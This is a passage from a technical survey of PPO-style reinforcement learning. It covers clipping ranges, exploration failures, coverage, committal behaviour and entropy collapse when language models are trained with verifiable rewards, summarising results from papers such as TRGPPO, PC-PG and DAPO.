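The left side is the divergence that results from changing the action's probability from *p* to *pX* and rescaling the other probabilities to fit. Raising the mediocre arm from 0.6 to 0.72 produces a divergence of 0.033, but raising the best arm from 0.2 to 0.24 produces only 0.0046, about a seventh as much. A constant ratio limit is therefore much stricter for rare actions than a KL limit. With δ set to 0.033, the highest probabilities that an update still rewards are these:

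| Old probability | Constant clip of 0.2 | TRGPPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 0.315 |
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.06 |

If we repeat the bandit's first update with TRGPPO's limits, the best arm's expected change is still negative, but it is about −0.004 instead of −0.024. The theorem for TRGPPO shows only that, with a suitable δ, its policy will be no further from the optimum than PPO's. In the bandit trials, TRGPPO found the optimum almost every time.

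Wang and colleagues then compared the algorithms on six robot tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, with ten runs each. They trained the humanoid for 20 million steps and the other robots for one million. The table gives the average reward over the last 40 per cent of episodes. SAC is soft actor-critic, a competing algorithm that reuses past experience.

| Task | TRGPPO | PPO | PPO with KL penalty | SAC |
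|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 7,075 | 6,621 | 3,612 | 6,536 |
| Reacher | −7.9 | −6.7 | −6.8 | −17.2 |
| Swimmer | 101.9 | 100.1 | 94.1 | 49 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,986 | 4,600 | 4,868 | 9,987 |
| Hopper | 3,201 | 2,849 | 3,019 | 3,021 |
| Walker | 3,887 | 3,276 | 3,524 | 2,570 |

TRGPPO beat PPO on every task except Reacher, in which an arm moves its tip to a target, by margins from 2 per cent on the swimmer to 19 per cent on the walker. SAC earned twice TRGPPO's reward on HalfCheetah and learned the humanoid task in far fewer steps, but it needed 182 minutes of computing per million steps, compared with 25 for TRGPPO and 24 for PPO. TRGPPO's policy entropy stayed clearly higher than PPO's, while its KL divergence was similar. Widening the clipping range to 0.6 for all actions failed on most tasks, so any benefit comes from widening it selectively.

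Later work on adaptive clipping ranges also has mixed results. *Dual-Adaptive Z-Score PPO* (Mahmoud and Kaabouch, 2026) sets the range for each sample from the action's probability and the size of its advantage. This method did best on LunarLander, a simulated landing task, but a variant based on advantages alone did best on Acrobot, a two-link pendulum, and ordinary PPO performed about as well on cart-pole. The same arithmetic applies to language models, where, as *DCPO* (2025) points out, a constant clipping range leaves the probabilities of rare tokens the least room to grow.

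A simpler proposal, *Decaying Clipping Range in Proximal Policy Optimization* (Farsang and Szegletes, 2021), shrinks the range during training, either linearly to zero or exponentially to 37 per cent of its initial value. The aim is to explore widely at first and less later. On the walker, the exponential version averaged 1,357 over the last 100 episodes, against 985 for a constant range. On the other five tasks the gains were smaller or absent, and the linear version did slightly worse than the constant range on HalfCheetah. Decay also does not solve the bandit's problem, because the limit is still proportional to the action's probability. If the range starts at the usual 0.2, it is never wider than the constant range, so any gain must come from the smaller steps late in training.

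### Soft clipping and a measure of distance

Chen, Diao and colleagues (2022), in *The Sufficiency of Off-Policyness and Soft Clipping*, remove the hard limit. Their algorithm, P3O, passes the ratio *r* through a sigmoid σ, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1:

$$L=\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\left(\frac{4}{\tau}\,\sigma\big(\tau(r_t-1)\big)\,\hat A_t\right)$$

The constant τ sets how quickly the curve flattens. With τ at 2, the incentive to raise a good action's probability is at full strength at a ratio of 1, then falls to 96 per cent at 1.2, 42 per cent at 2 and 7 per cent at 3. Under PPO's clip, the incentive is zero from 1.2 onwards. Without a hard limit the policy could move very far on a single batch, so P3O also includes a KL penalty, whose weight needs tuning.

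To compare how far PPO and P3O move, Chen and colleagues define DEON, short for "deviation from on-policy learning", as the largest value of |r − 1| among the collected samples. A rise in probability from 0.1 to 0.2 gives a DEON of 1, and a rise from 0.00001 to 0.10001 gives 10,000, although both are increases of 0.1. On three simulated robots, P3O's average DEON reached as much as 60, while PPO's dropped close to zero. P3O also earned more reward than PPO on these robots and on three Atari games, with four runs per task. Chen and colleagues conclude that much better policies exist outside PPO's clipping range.

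The rewards support that conclusion better than DEON does, because DEON measures how far the policy moves rather than how much it explores. If a bell curve keeps its centre but becomes ten times narrower, the density at the centre rises tenfold and DEON is at least 9, although the policy now explores far less. DEON is also a maximum, so a single unusual sample can determine its value. The reward comparison depends on the settings used. On HalfCheetah, PPO worked best with a learning rate that fell during training and P3O with a constant one, and P3O scored higher when each had its best settings.

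### A bell curve that narrows too soon

*PPO-CMA* (Hämäläinen, Babadi and colleagues, 2018) shows that PPO can reduce the bell curve's standard deviation σ long before its centre μ is close to the best action. The test problem has no states, and each action consists of two numbers. The reward is minus the sum of their squares, so the best action is zero for both. PPO's samples bunched together while still some way from this action, and progress was then slow.

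Averaging the reward over the bell curve explains why. For each of the two values,

$$\mathbb{E}(\text{reward})=-(\mu^2+\sigma^2)$$

A smaller σ raises the average reward for any μ, even when μ is far from zero and wider sampling would help the policy move towards it. The objective includes only the reward that the current policy earns, not the improvement that wider sampling could bring in later updates.

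The trust region then makes a narrow curve slow to move. If σ stays the same and μ shifts by *d*, the KL divergence is d²/(2σ²), so a limit of 0.01 allows a shift of 0.14 standard deviations per update. Suppose the best angle for a robot's knee is 10 degrees from the current centre. The policy can get there in about 7 updates if its standard deviation is 10 degrees, but it needs about 71 if its standard deviation is 1 degree. PPO's clip has a similar effect, because the probability ratio also depends on distances measured in standard deviations.

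PPO-CMA's remedy comes from CMA-ES, an optimisation method that adapts the width and shape of its sampling distribution. PPO-CMA uses separate networks for the centre and the spread, and updates the spread first. For example, if the centre is at 0 and the good actions in a batch were 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2, their typical distance from the old centre is about 1, so the distribution stays wide in the direction of progress. If the centre moved to 1.0 first, the standard deviation estimated from the same actions would be only 0.16. PPO-CMA also trains the spread on several past batches, so that steady movement in one direction keeps the distribution wide. It removes clipping and trains only on actions with positive advantages, replacing each bad action with its mirror image on the other side of the centre.

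On nine fairly simple tasks from Roboschool, a set of simulated robots, PPO-CMA did better than PPO on all but the inverted pendulum, where it started more slowly. Hämäläinen and colleagues tuned both algorithms in a search of 31,500 training runs, which included five weights for PPO's entropy bonus. PPO-CMA also did clearly better on a MuJoCo humanoid, though with only three runs. Only part of the gain comes from the spread. On a scale where the full algorithm scores 1, a version without any of the three additions scored 0.57. Updating the spread separately raised this to 0.71, and using past batches raised it to 0.82. Mirroring the bad actions, which mainly helps to place the centre, raised it to 1.

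Hämäläinen and colleagues note that the most impressive early PPO results on Roboschool came from reducing σ on a hand-tuned schedule instead of letting the gradient set it. In *Proximal Policy Optimization via Enhanced Exploration Efficiency*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) compared a fixed σ on HalfCheetah with one that fell as the return rose. Training reached a return of about 4,000 with the fixed σ and about 5,000 with the falling one, but the falling σ worked well only from an initial value of 0.6. All other settings got stuck to some degree, even though HalfCheetah gives a reward at every step.

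*Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the premature collapse of σ as a known issue in PPO. It also reports a formal and an experimental link between σ and *loss of plasticity*, a network's declining ability to learn from new data. Earlier theory showed that policy gradients become noisier as σ approaches zero. The gradient with respect to μ is proportional to (a − μ)/σ², and since a − μ is typically about as large as σ, the gradient's typical size grows as 1/σ.

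### What an entropy bonus costs

The usual defence against early narrowing is the entropy bonus. According to *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters* (2026), the device goes back to policy-gradient work of 1991 and became standard practice in 2016. The entropy of a bell curve is ln σ plus a constant, so a bonus of weight *w* adds w ln σ to the objective. In the quadratic example, the best σ is then

$$\sigma=\sqrt{w/2}$$

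A weight of 0.01 gives a σ of 0.07. The centre μ does not appear in the formula, so the bonus keeps the curve from narrowing below a certain width but does not widen it when the best action is far away. The width also depends on the scale of the rewards. If they were a hundred times larger, the same weight would keep σ at only 0.007. This is one reason a single weight does not suit every task, and Hämäläinen and colleagues call it difficult to tune. Because the bonus keeps σ above zero, the policy also goes on missing the best action by a random amount.

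An entropy bonus does the most harm where only a few actions are right. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (2025) compares PPO with SAC, which makes entropy part of the return itself. SAC did worse on three tasks with realistic dynamics: a quadrotor, a fast wheeled vehicle and a four-legged robot. In one situation the vehicle had to brake to get back on its path. PPO's policy braked, while SAC's steered left and kept moving forward. SAC was clearly better on three other tasks, including Acrobot and the hopper. PPO's entropy bonus is a weaker form of the same incentive, so the result is better evidence that a large entropy weight can do harm than of how much harm a small one does.

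Other methods change the structure of the noise as well as its width. *Where Entropy Is Measured Matters* lists several, including "pink noise", which is correlated over time. A joint that receives pink noise tends to push in one direction for a while instead of jittering around its centre.

### Plateaus from steps that are too large

Defenders of PPO can argue that these failures come mostly from small batches and poor settings. In the bandit, the problem disappeared when the batch contained every arm. With thousands of simulated robots and a reward at every step, a well-tuned PPO often performs strongly without any of these remedies.

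In *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments*, Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026) attribute some plateaus to the opposite fault, updates that are too large. They compare each PPO update to one step of an optimiser with noisy gradients. If the steps are too large for the noise, the optimiser jumps back and forth around a good solution without reaching it. They tested this on a locomotion task with 512 different simulated bodies, using a variant of PPO that pulls the policy towards a running average of its past versions. With a weak pull, learning reached a plateau although the updates and gradients stayed large. When they strengthened the pull, the same policy immediately resumed learning, and when they weakened it again, performance fell. In ordinary PPO, too wide a clip also caused early plateaus, and larger batches made them less likely.

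Beukman and colleagues advise running more simulations in parallel, which gives each update more data and a smaller effective step, while leaving the learning rate and the size of each portion of the batch unchanged. On a set of difficult robot tasks, they took the code of an earlier study in which PPO had trailed a newer algorithm and reduced the portion size from 98,304 to 16,384. This markedly improved PPO and narrowed the gap. In Kinetix, a large family of randomly generated physics puzzles, the standard configuration stopped improving before ten billion steps and then got worse. With over a million simulations on 128 graphics processors, PPO kept improving up to a trillion steps. They call this improvement monotonic, but they are describing the average curve of three runs, which does not guarantee that every update improves the policy.

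These results need not contradict the case for wider clipping, because TRGPPO widened the range only for rare actions and left the overall divergence about the same. A uniformly wide clip failed in both studies. A plateau looks the same on a reward curve whether the policy has stopped exploring or is overshooting, but the two problems need opposite remedies. Low entropy would suggest that the policy has stopped exploring, and large updates without progress would suggest that it is overshooting.

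A robot that learns in the real world also can't use massive parallel simulation. It could collect experience until a batch is large enough, as Beukman and colleagues suggest when parallel simulation is impractical, but a batch that a million simulators fill in moments would take one robot years. Beukman and colleagues don't claim to have solved exploration. They accept that a policy can become nearly deterministic too early in some settings, and they limit their analysis to dense rewards, where a small change in behaviour produces a small change in reward.

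## Why small on-policy steps can miss distant rewards

When a task gives a reward at almost every step, nearly every batch contains some evidence about which small changes would help. If the only reward comes after a long sequence of correct actions, a policy that explores by chance may never collect such evidence. An exact trust region would not change this, because it limits how far the policy moves on the data it has and does not bring in new data.

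### A chain of twenty junctions

Suppose the robot must pass 20 junctions in a row to reach its charging point. At each junction, one exit leads onwards and three lead to dead ends, where the episode stops. The robot earns 1 point for arriving and nothing otherwise, and we ignore discounting. If it chooses every exit with probability 0.25, it arrives with probability 0.25²⁰, or about once in 1.1 trillion episodes. With 10 junctions it would arrive about once in a million episodes, and with 5 it would arrive about once in 1,024.

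Until the first arrival, every return in the data is zero. The critic learns to predict zero, so every estimated advantage is also zero. The surrogate objective then has the same value for all policies, so its gradient is zero and the policy does not change. Small errors in the critic can make the policy drift, but not specifically towards the correct exits. An entropy bonus does not help, because the policy is already as random as it can be. If the policy does not change, monotonic improvement holds trivially, because the expected return stays the same.

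More simulation is of limited help. The longest run by Beukman and colleagues lasted a trillion steps. A random attempt at this chain lasts 1.3 steps on average, so a run of that length would have about an even chance of reaching the end at least once. One success would not solve the problem. If PPO's clip lets the probability of each correct exit rise from 0.25 to 0.30, the robot reaches the end 38 times as often as before, but still only once in 29 billion episodes. After the update, PPO discards the successful episode with the rest of the batch.

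The main obstacle is that the robot has no information about the value of junctions it has never reached, not that its steps are small. If the algorithm had the exact advantage of every exit at every junction, which would include this information, small steps would be enough. The correct exit's advantage at the first junction is only about 3 in a trillion, but a trust-region step goes to the edge of the region however small the advantages are. With the KL divergence limited to 0.01 in every state, the first update would raise each correct exit's probability from 0.25 to 0.31 and make arrival almost 100 times as likely. After about 12 updates, the robot would choose correctly 95 per cent of the time and complete a third of its attempts.

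*Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) makes a similar argument with a chain that is easier to cross. Two actions move the agent one step back, and one moves it forward. A random policy needs 3(2ⁿ − n − 1) steps on average to cross the chain, which is more than 10¹⁵ when n is 50.

Kakade and Langford's other example has only two states, and the policy needs to improve in both. It starts by spending 80 per cent of its time in one state and 20 per cent in the other. As it learns to stay in the first state, it visits the second less and learns more slowly there. The share of time in the second state drops as low as one ten-millionth, while the average reward plateaus. They calculated this for the exact gradient and infinitely small steps, so learning never lowers the return, but it almost eliminates the visits needed for further improvement.

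### Coverage

*Coverage* is the degree to which the training data include the states that a good policy would visit. Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, measure how far it falls short with the *distribution mismatch coefficient*:

$$D_\infty=\max_s\frac{d^*(s)}{\mu(s)}$$

Here d\*(s) is roughly the fraction of time that an optimal policy spends in state *s*, and μ(s) is the probability that a training episode starts there. On the chain, every episode starts at the first junction, so μ is zero at the other 19 and the coefficient is infinite. If each episode started at a junction chosen at random, μ would be 1/20 at every junction. An optimal policy also spends 1/20 of its time at each junction, so the coefficient would be 1, the best possible value.

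Random starting points would make the task much easier. One episode in 20 would begin at the last junction, where a random exit is correct one time in four. Across all starting points, the robot would reach the end in about one episode in 60. It could learn the correct exit at the last junction first, then at the one before it, and so on back to the beginning.

Proofs that policy gradients reach the best possible policy usually assume coverage, because without it the gradient can be small even when the policy is far from optimal. A policy's actions in a state it rarely visits have almost no effect on its return, so the gradient there is close to zero even if another action would lead to a large reward. Agarwal and colleagues show that a policy with a zero gradient is close to optimal only up to a factor that depends on the mismatch coefficient. If the coefficient is infinite, the result puts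 no limit on how far the policy is from optimal.

Kakade and Langford obtained coverage by assuming a *restart distribution*, which lets the algorithm start the system in states drawn from a distribution the designer chooses. They note that this requires much less than a full model of the environment, but much more than learning from experience without resets. Miani, Parton and Romito (2021) point out in *Curious Explorer* that the coverage assumption rarely holds in real problems. A simulator can place the robot at the last junction, but a physical robot usually has to get there itself.

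Coverage also affects learning speed. For plain gradient ascent on the action probabilities, the 2019 bound on the number of updates grows with the square of the mismatch coefficient, so a coefficient ten times larger raises the bound a hundredfold. Agarwal and colleagues also prove that first-order methods cannot avoid some dependence on coverage, even with exact gradients.

The *natural gradient* is an exception. It rescales the ordinary gradient so that the length of a step measures the change in the policy's action probabilities instead of the change in its parameters. TRPO's update approximates a step of this kind. With exact gradients and a separate parameter for every action in every state, the natural gradient comes within ε of the best return after at most

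$$\frac{2}{(1-\gamma)^2\,\varepsilon}$$

updates, whatever the coverage. If γ is 0.99, rewards lie between 0 and 1 and ε is 1, that is 20,000 updates. The reason is the same as on the chain, where exact advantages made exploration unnecessary.

Coverage matters again once a network has to estimate the advantages from samples. If its squared error averages 0.01 over the training states, the average over the states that an optimal policy visits can be up to D∞ times as large. When D∞ is 1,000, that average can reach 10. Agarwal and colleagues treat this as a case of *distribution shift*, where a model fitted to one set of data may do badly on another.

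### Committing too early

Even when every action earns a reward, a policy can settle on a worse one before it has properly tried the best. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, showed this for the natural gradient on a bandit with two arms that always pay 1 and 0. When the policy draws an arm *a*, the update changes that arm's score, from which the policy computes its probability, by

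$$\alpha\,\frac{r(a)-b}{\pi(a)}$$

where α is the step size and *b* is a *baseline*, a number that the algorithm subtracts from the reward. With a baseline of −1, the difference is positive for both arms. Each draw of the worthless arm therefore makes the next such draw more likely. Out of 100 runs at each of three step sizes, 5, 14 and 22 per cent ended on the worthless arm, with the most failures at the largest step size. Chung and colleagues call this *committal behaviour*.

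*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) compares the natural gradient with the plain policy gradient. For example, suppose two actions give rewards of 1 and 0.5, both start with a probability of 0.5, and the algorithm uses a step size of 1 and no baseline. If the policy happens to draw only the worse action, the natural gradient raises that action's score by at least 0.5 each time, while the plain gradient's steps shrink as the action's probability approaches 1.

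| Draws of the worse action in a row | Natural gradient: better action's probability | Natural gradient: chance of such a run | Plain gradient: better action's probability | Plain gradient: chance of such a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.003 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| 100 | below 10⁻²⁰ | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.006 |

With the natural gradient, the chance of an unbroken run levels off at about 24 per cent, and in those cases the policy never tries the better action. With the plain gradient, the chance keeps falling towards zero, so the policy eventually tries the better action. The rewards in this example contain no noise, so the bad luck comes entirely from which actions the policy draws.

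Mei and colleagues define the *committal rate* of an algorithm on an action *a* by supposing that the algorithm draws *a* at every step:

$$\kappa(a)=\sup\left\{\alpha\ge 0:\ t^{\alpha}\left(1-\pi_t(a)\right)\ \text{stays bounded as } t\to\infty\right\}$$

In this formula α is an exponent, not a step size. The rate is 1 if the combined probability of the other actions shrinks like 1/t, and 2 if it shrinks like 1/t². The plain gradient has a rate of 1. The natural gradient has an infinite rate because it makes that probability shrink exponentially.

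Their main theorem is that an algorithm can be certain to reach the best policy only if its committal rate is at most 1 on every worse action. The chance of drawing a worse action forever is the product of its probabilities at each step. This product is above zero exactly when the probabilities of drawing something else add up to a finite number. At a rate of 1, those probabilities shrink in proportion to 1, 1/2, 1/3, …, whose sum grows without limit, so the policy is sure to try something else eventually. At a rate of 2, they shrink in proportion to 1, 1/4, 1/9, …, whose sum is finite, so the policy may never do so. A low rate is not sufficient, because an algorithm that never changes its policy has a rate of zero and learns nothing.

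A second theorem turns this into a trade-off for algorithms that commit equally fast to the best action and to some worse one. Such an algorithm either is certain to find the best action, with error shrinking no faster than 1/t, or sometimes converges faster but has some chance of failing. Mei and colleagues conclude that TRPO and PPO, which they class as natural-gradient methods, need several runs from different random seeds.

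That conclusion goes further than the theorems, because most of the analysis concerns problems with one state and rewards without noise, and TRPO and PPO normally use the critic's value estimate as a baseline. Chung and colleagues plotted 15 runs of the natural gradient on a three-armed bandit with the value function as the baseline, and all of them reached the best arm, though convergence could be slow. A good critic therefore makes this kind of failure less likely than the theorem suggests. Switching to the plain gradient is not an attractive remedy, since it can stay on a plateau for a very long time even when it is computed exactly.

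Running the natural gradient several times and keeping the best result works on a bandit. If each run fails with probability 0.3, the probability that ten independent runs all fail is about six in a million. But on the chain, ten runs would only reduce the expected wait for a first arrival from 1.1 trillion episodes to 110 billion per run.

### Bonuses for novelty

A more direct remedy is to reward the robot for reaching unfamiliar states. If it could reliably return to the furthest junction it has found, it would need about four attempts to find each new exit, or about 80 in total. The simplest bonus depends on how often the robot has visited a state, and might be 1/√n for the *n*th visit. Counting fails when the robot relies on camera images, because it almost never receives exactly the same image twice.

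*Random network distillation* (RND), a method by Burda and colleagues, replaces the count with a prediction error. A neural network with fixed random weights turns each observation into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to predict these numbers from the observations the robot collects. The second network's error is small for observations like those it has trained on and usually larger for new ones. PPO then maximises the reward plus a bonus that grows with this error. The bonus can be as high for the bottom of the staircase as for an unexplored corridor.

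In *PC-PG*, Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues (2020) tested PPO with and without RND on a task called the bidirectional diabolical combination lock. The first action selects one of two locks. At each level of either lock, one of ten actions leads onwards and the other nine lead to a permanent dead state. One lock gives 5 points at the end and the other gives 2. Every correct move incurs a small penalty, but moving to the dead state incurs none. The table shows the share of 20 runs in which each method succeeded, including PC-PG, the paper's proposed method.

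| Levels in each lock | PPO | PPO with RND | PC-PG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 15 | 0.00 | 0.55 | 1.00 |

The lock is harder than the chain in one respect, because its immediate rewards are misleading. With five levels, random actions open a lock once in 100,000 attempts, which is rare, but a simulator can run that many. PPO fails because it learns from the penalties first and heads for the dead state. As it does so, its return rises from slightly below zero to zero, even though the policy is becoming less likely to open the lock.

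With RND, PPO gets past the penalties and reaches the end of one lock. But the policy then quickly becomes almost deterministic and stops exploring the other lock. Since nothing at the start indicates which lock pays 5 points, PPO finds the larger reward about half the time. The success rates at 5, 10 and 15 levels differ by no more than three runs out of 20, so they show no trend. With two levels, the RND bonus made PPO worse.

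### Optimism about untried actions

Unlike PPO, *optimistic policy optimisation*, which Cai and colleagues and Efroni and colleagues developed in 2020, keeps all the data it collects. The algorithm uses the stored data to estimate where each action leads and what it earns. It then computes the value of each action in this estimated model, with a bonus that is larger where the data are scarcer. An action that the robot has hardly tried therefore gets a value near the top of the range that the data allow. Finally, the policy takes a small step towards the actions with high optimistic values:

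$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a|s)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{old}}(a|s)\,\exp\left(\eta\,\hat Q(s,a)\right)$$

where η is the step size and Q̂ is the optimistic value. On a single-state problem with exact values, this is the natural-gradient update. The method thus keeps the small steps of a trust region and changes the advantages that guide them. On the chain, an untried exit starts with a value of about 1. Once the robot has found that it leads to a dead end, its value falls while those of the other untried exits remain high. The estimated advantages are no longer all zero, long before the first arrival.

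When the number of states is finite, the data the method needs grows polynomially with the number of states, the number of actions and the length of the task. For ordinary policy gradients, it can grow exponentially with the length. However, the method needs an accurate estimated model. According to the PC-PG paper, the guarantees for this approach depend on the worst error anywhere in the model, including in states that a good policy would never visit.

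### Policy covers

PC-PG (policy cover–policy gradient) builds its own restart distribution, although every episode must still begin at the normal starting point. It trains a series of policies and keeps them all. The *policy cover* is the average of their visits to each state and action. State–action pairs that are rare in the cover earn a bonus of 1/(1 − γ), the largest return the original task could give if each reward is at most 1.

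PC-PG begins each training episode by running a randomly chosen earlier policy for a random number of steps. The new policy then takes over, and natural-gradient updates improve its reward plus bonus. After training the new policy, PC-PG adds it to the cover and moves the bonuses to whatever remains unfamiliar. On the chain, a policy that reaches the seventh junction becomes the starting point for finding the seventh exit. Later training cannot erase the route because PC-PG stores this policy.

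Agarwal and colleagues prove that PC-PG finds a nearly optimal policy with high probability, without assuming coverage. When the number of states is finite, the number of samples it needs grows polynomially with the size of the problem and the accuracy required. The proof also covers larger problems in which rewards and transitions are linear in known features. PC-PG tolerates errors in those features better than the optimistic methods do, because its guarantee depends on the error over the states that a good policy visits.

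The theorem does not apply to the lock experiment, which combined the cover with PPO and neural networks. The experiment also made new states easy to recognise, because every method's input directly identified the current lock, state and time step. The evidence from image input is more modest. In mazes without reward, presented as images, PC-PG visited far more locations in 10 million steps than PPO with RND, while plain PPO hardly extended its range. In a task in which a car earns 100 points for climbing a hill but loses a little reward each time it uses the engine, plain PPO learned to do nothing. PC-PG found a good policy in all five runs, and PPO with RND did so in only some.

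Curious Explorer, a method by Miani and colleagues, separates exploration from learning the task. It first ignores the real reward and trains a series of policies to visit neglected states, then uses those policies to supply starting states for an ordinary learning algorithm. They tested it with TRPO on a combination lock and on a chain where one of four actions moves the agent forward and the others move it back, with ten runs for each setting. With 5 levels, the new starting states did not help. With 10 they clearly improved TRPO's return, and with 20 the gain was large. The trust region was the same in each comparison, so the improvement came from better coverage of the states.

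REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, earned no reward on either task at 20 levels, even when the new starting states gave it better coverage. The exploration phase also needs a lot of its own data, and Miani and colleagues acknowledge that separating it from learning the task is inefficient.

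## Loss of variety when language models are trained with PPO-style methods

A language model begins reinforcement learning with a large advantage over the robot at the chain of junctions. It has already learned from a vast amount of text which continuations make sense, so for many problems some of its first sampled answers are correct. Reinforcement learning then makes correct answers more common, but it also tends to make the answers more alike, and a model that has stopped producing unusual answers cannot learn from them. PPO's clip is one cause of this loss of variety, and changing the clip's limits can slow it.

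### Verifiable rewards and GRPO

In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), a program scores each answer, for example by comparing the result of a calculation with the known solution or by running the model's code against tests. The reward is usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and it comes only at the end of an answer that may be thousands of tokens long.

GRPO needs no critic, because it compares answers to the same problem. In a group of G answers with rewards R, answer *i* has the advantage

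$$\hat A_i=\frac{R_i-\text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

Every token in the answer receives this same advantage. The objective then applies PPO's clip to each token separately:

$$L(\theta)=\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{T_i}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i}\min\left(r_{i,t}\hat A_i,\ \text{clip}(r_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon_{\text{low}},\,1+\epsilon_{\text{high}})\,\hat A_i\right)$$

where T is the length of the answer in tokens and *r* is the token's probability ratio. PPO and the original GRPO use the same value, usually 0.2, for both limits. The original GRPO also subtracts a KL penalty for moving away from a frozen copy of the starting model, which many later versions leave out.

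If 2 answers out of 16 are correct, each correct one has an advantage of +2.65 and each wrong one has −0.38. False starts within a correct answer also get +2.65, because the reward does not distinguish them from useful steps. If all 16 answers are correct or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the problem contributes nothing to the update.

### Entropy collapse

*Entropy collapse* is a large fall in policy entropy during training, to a very low level. For a language model, researchers usually compute the entropy of the next-token distribution at each position and average it over the sampled answers.

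A collapse slows learning because GRPO depends on differences between the attempts in a group. If a model solves a hard problem in 1 per cent of its attempts, about 15 per cent of groups of 16 contain a correct answer. If training on other problems reduces the success rate to 0.1 per cent, only 1.6 per cent of groups do. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof that, without entropy control, the size of the policy gradient is at most twice the entropy, so learning stalls as entropy approaches zero. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that models with a more severe collapse were more poorly calibrated, meaning that their confidence was a worse guide to whether they were right.

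The cause lies partly in the rewards themselves. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trace the change in entropy to a covariance:

$$\Delta H\approx-\mathrm{Cov}_{a\sim\pi}\left(\ln\pi(a|s),\ \Delta z(a)\right)$$

Here z(a) is the token's *logit*, the score from which the network computes the token's probability. If an update mostly raises the logits of tokens that are already likely, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. In the experiments, the covariance stayed mostly positive throughout training.

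Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *On the Entropy Dynamics in Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, work out the effect of a single sampled token. They give each token a score

$$h(a)=\pi(a|s)\left(\ln\pi(a|s)+H\right)$$

which is positive if the token's probability is above e⁻ᴴ and negative if it is below. One GRPO step on token *a* then changes the entropy by

$$\Delta H\approx-\alpha\left(h(a)-\mathbb{E}_{b\sim\pi}(h(b))\right)$$

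where α is the learning rate times the ratio times the advantage. For example, suppose that the model has three possible next tokens, with probabilities of 0.9, 0.09 and 0.01. The entropy is 0.36, so e⁻ᴴ is 0.70. The scores are 0.23, −0.18 and −0.04, and their average under the policy is 0.19. Rewarding the first token therefore lowers entropy, and rewarding either of the others raises it.

The term in brackets averages to zero over the policy's own samples, so the rises and falls would cancel out if rewards were unrelated to which tokens the model chose. But correct answers tend to consist of tokens that already have high probability under a competent model, so RLVR mostly rewards likely tokens.

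### Does reward cost entropy?

Cui and colleagues also fitted a formula to the relation between entropy H and test performance R:

$$R=-a\,e^{H}+b$$

The constants *a* and *b* come from the data. With invented values of *a* = 10 and *b* = 60, performance rises by 10.7 points as entropy falls from 1.0 to 0.5, and by another 6.5 as entropy falls from 0.5 to zero. It can then rise no further than *b* − *a*, or 50 points. Cui and colleagues conclude that the model gains performance by losing entropy, and that performance reaches a predictable ceiling when no entropy is left.

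The formula describes runs without entropy control, so the ceiling may not apply to runs that use it. A fitted curve also can't show whether entropy drives performance or performance drives entropy. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes the findings on entropy and performance as conflicting and asks whether either directly causes the other.

### The limit on rare tokens

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, attributes part of the collapse to the upper clipping limit. In its early training runs with PPO and GRPO, entropy fell quickly and the answers in some groups became nearly identical. As with the best arm of the three-armed bandit, the clip limits a token's gain to an amount proportional to its current probability. The table shows the highest probability one batch can reward, at the usual upper limit and at the higher one DAPO adopted.

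| Old probability | Upper limit of 0.2 | Upper limit of 0.28 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.0128 |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.128 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | no effective limit |
| 0.9 | no effective limit | no effective limit |

At an upper limit of 0.2, the clip would let a token with a probability of 0.9 rise to 1.08, which is above the maximum of 1, so the clip never stops it from rising. In DAPO's runs, the tokens that reached the upper limit had a mean probability below 0.2. DAPO raises this limit to 0.28, and the gains compound over batches. A token that hits the limit in every batch takes 22 batches to rise from 0.01 to 0.5 at the old limit and 16 at the new one. DAPO keeps the lower limit at 0.2, on the grounds that loosening it would push rare tokens' probabilities to zero.

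The higher limit kept entropy up. Its effect on accuracy was smaller. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open model with 32 billion parameters, and tested it on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. They added one technique at a time:

| Version | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 30 |
| + ignore answers cut off at the length limit | 36 |
| + raise the upper clipping limit | 38 |
| + penalise overlong answers gradually | 41 |
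| + give every token equal weight, not every answer | 42 |
| + replace problems with all answers right or all wrong | 50 |

The higher limit accounts for 2 of the 20 points gained, or less than one problem in 30. The largest gain, 8 points, came from discarding the groups whose advantages are all zero. Each gain also depends on the order in which the researchers added the techniques, so the table does not show what the higher limit would achieve alone.

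### The two halves of the clip

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why the upper limit matters. They study separately the upper clip, which acts on good tokens with a ratio above 1 + ε_high, and the lower clip, which acts on bad tokens with a ratio below 1 − ε_low. Their first theorem splits the change in entropy in a state into three parts:

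$$\Delta H\approx\eta\,d(s)\left(U+C_{\text{low}}-C_{\text{high}}\right)$$

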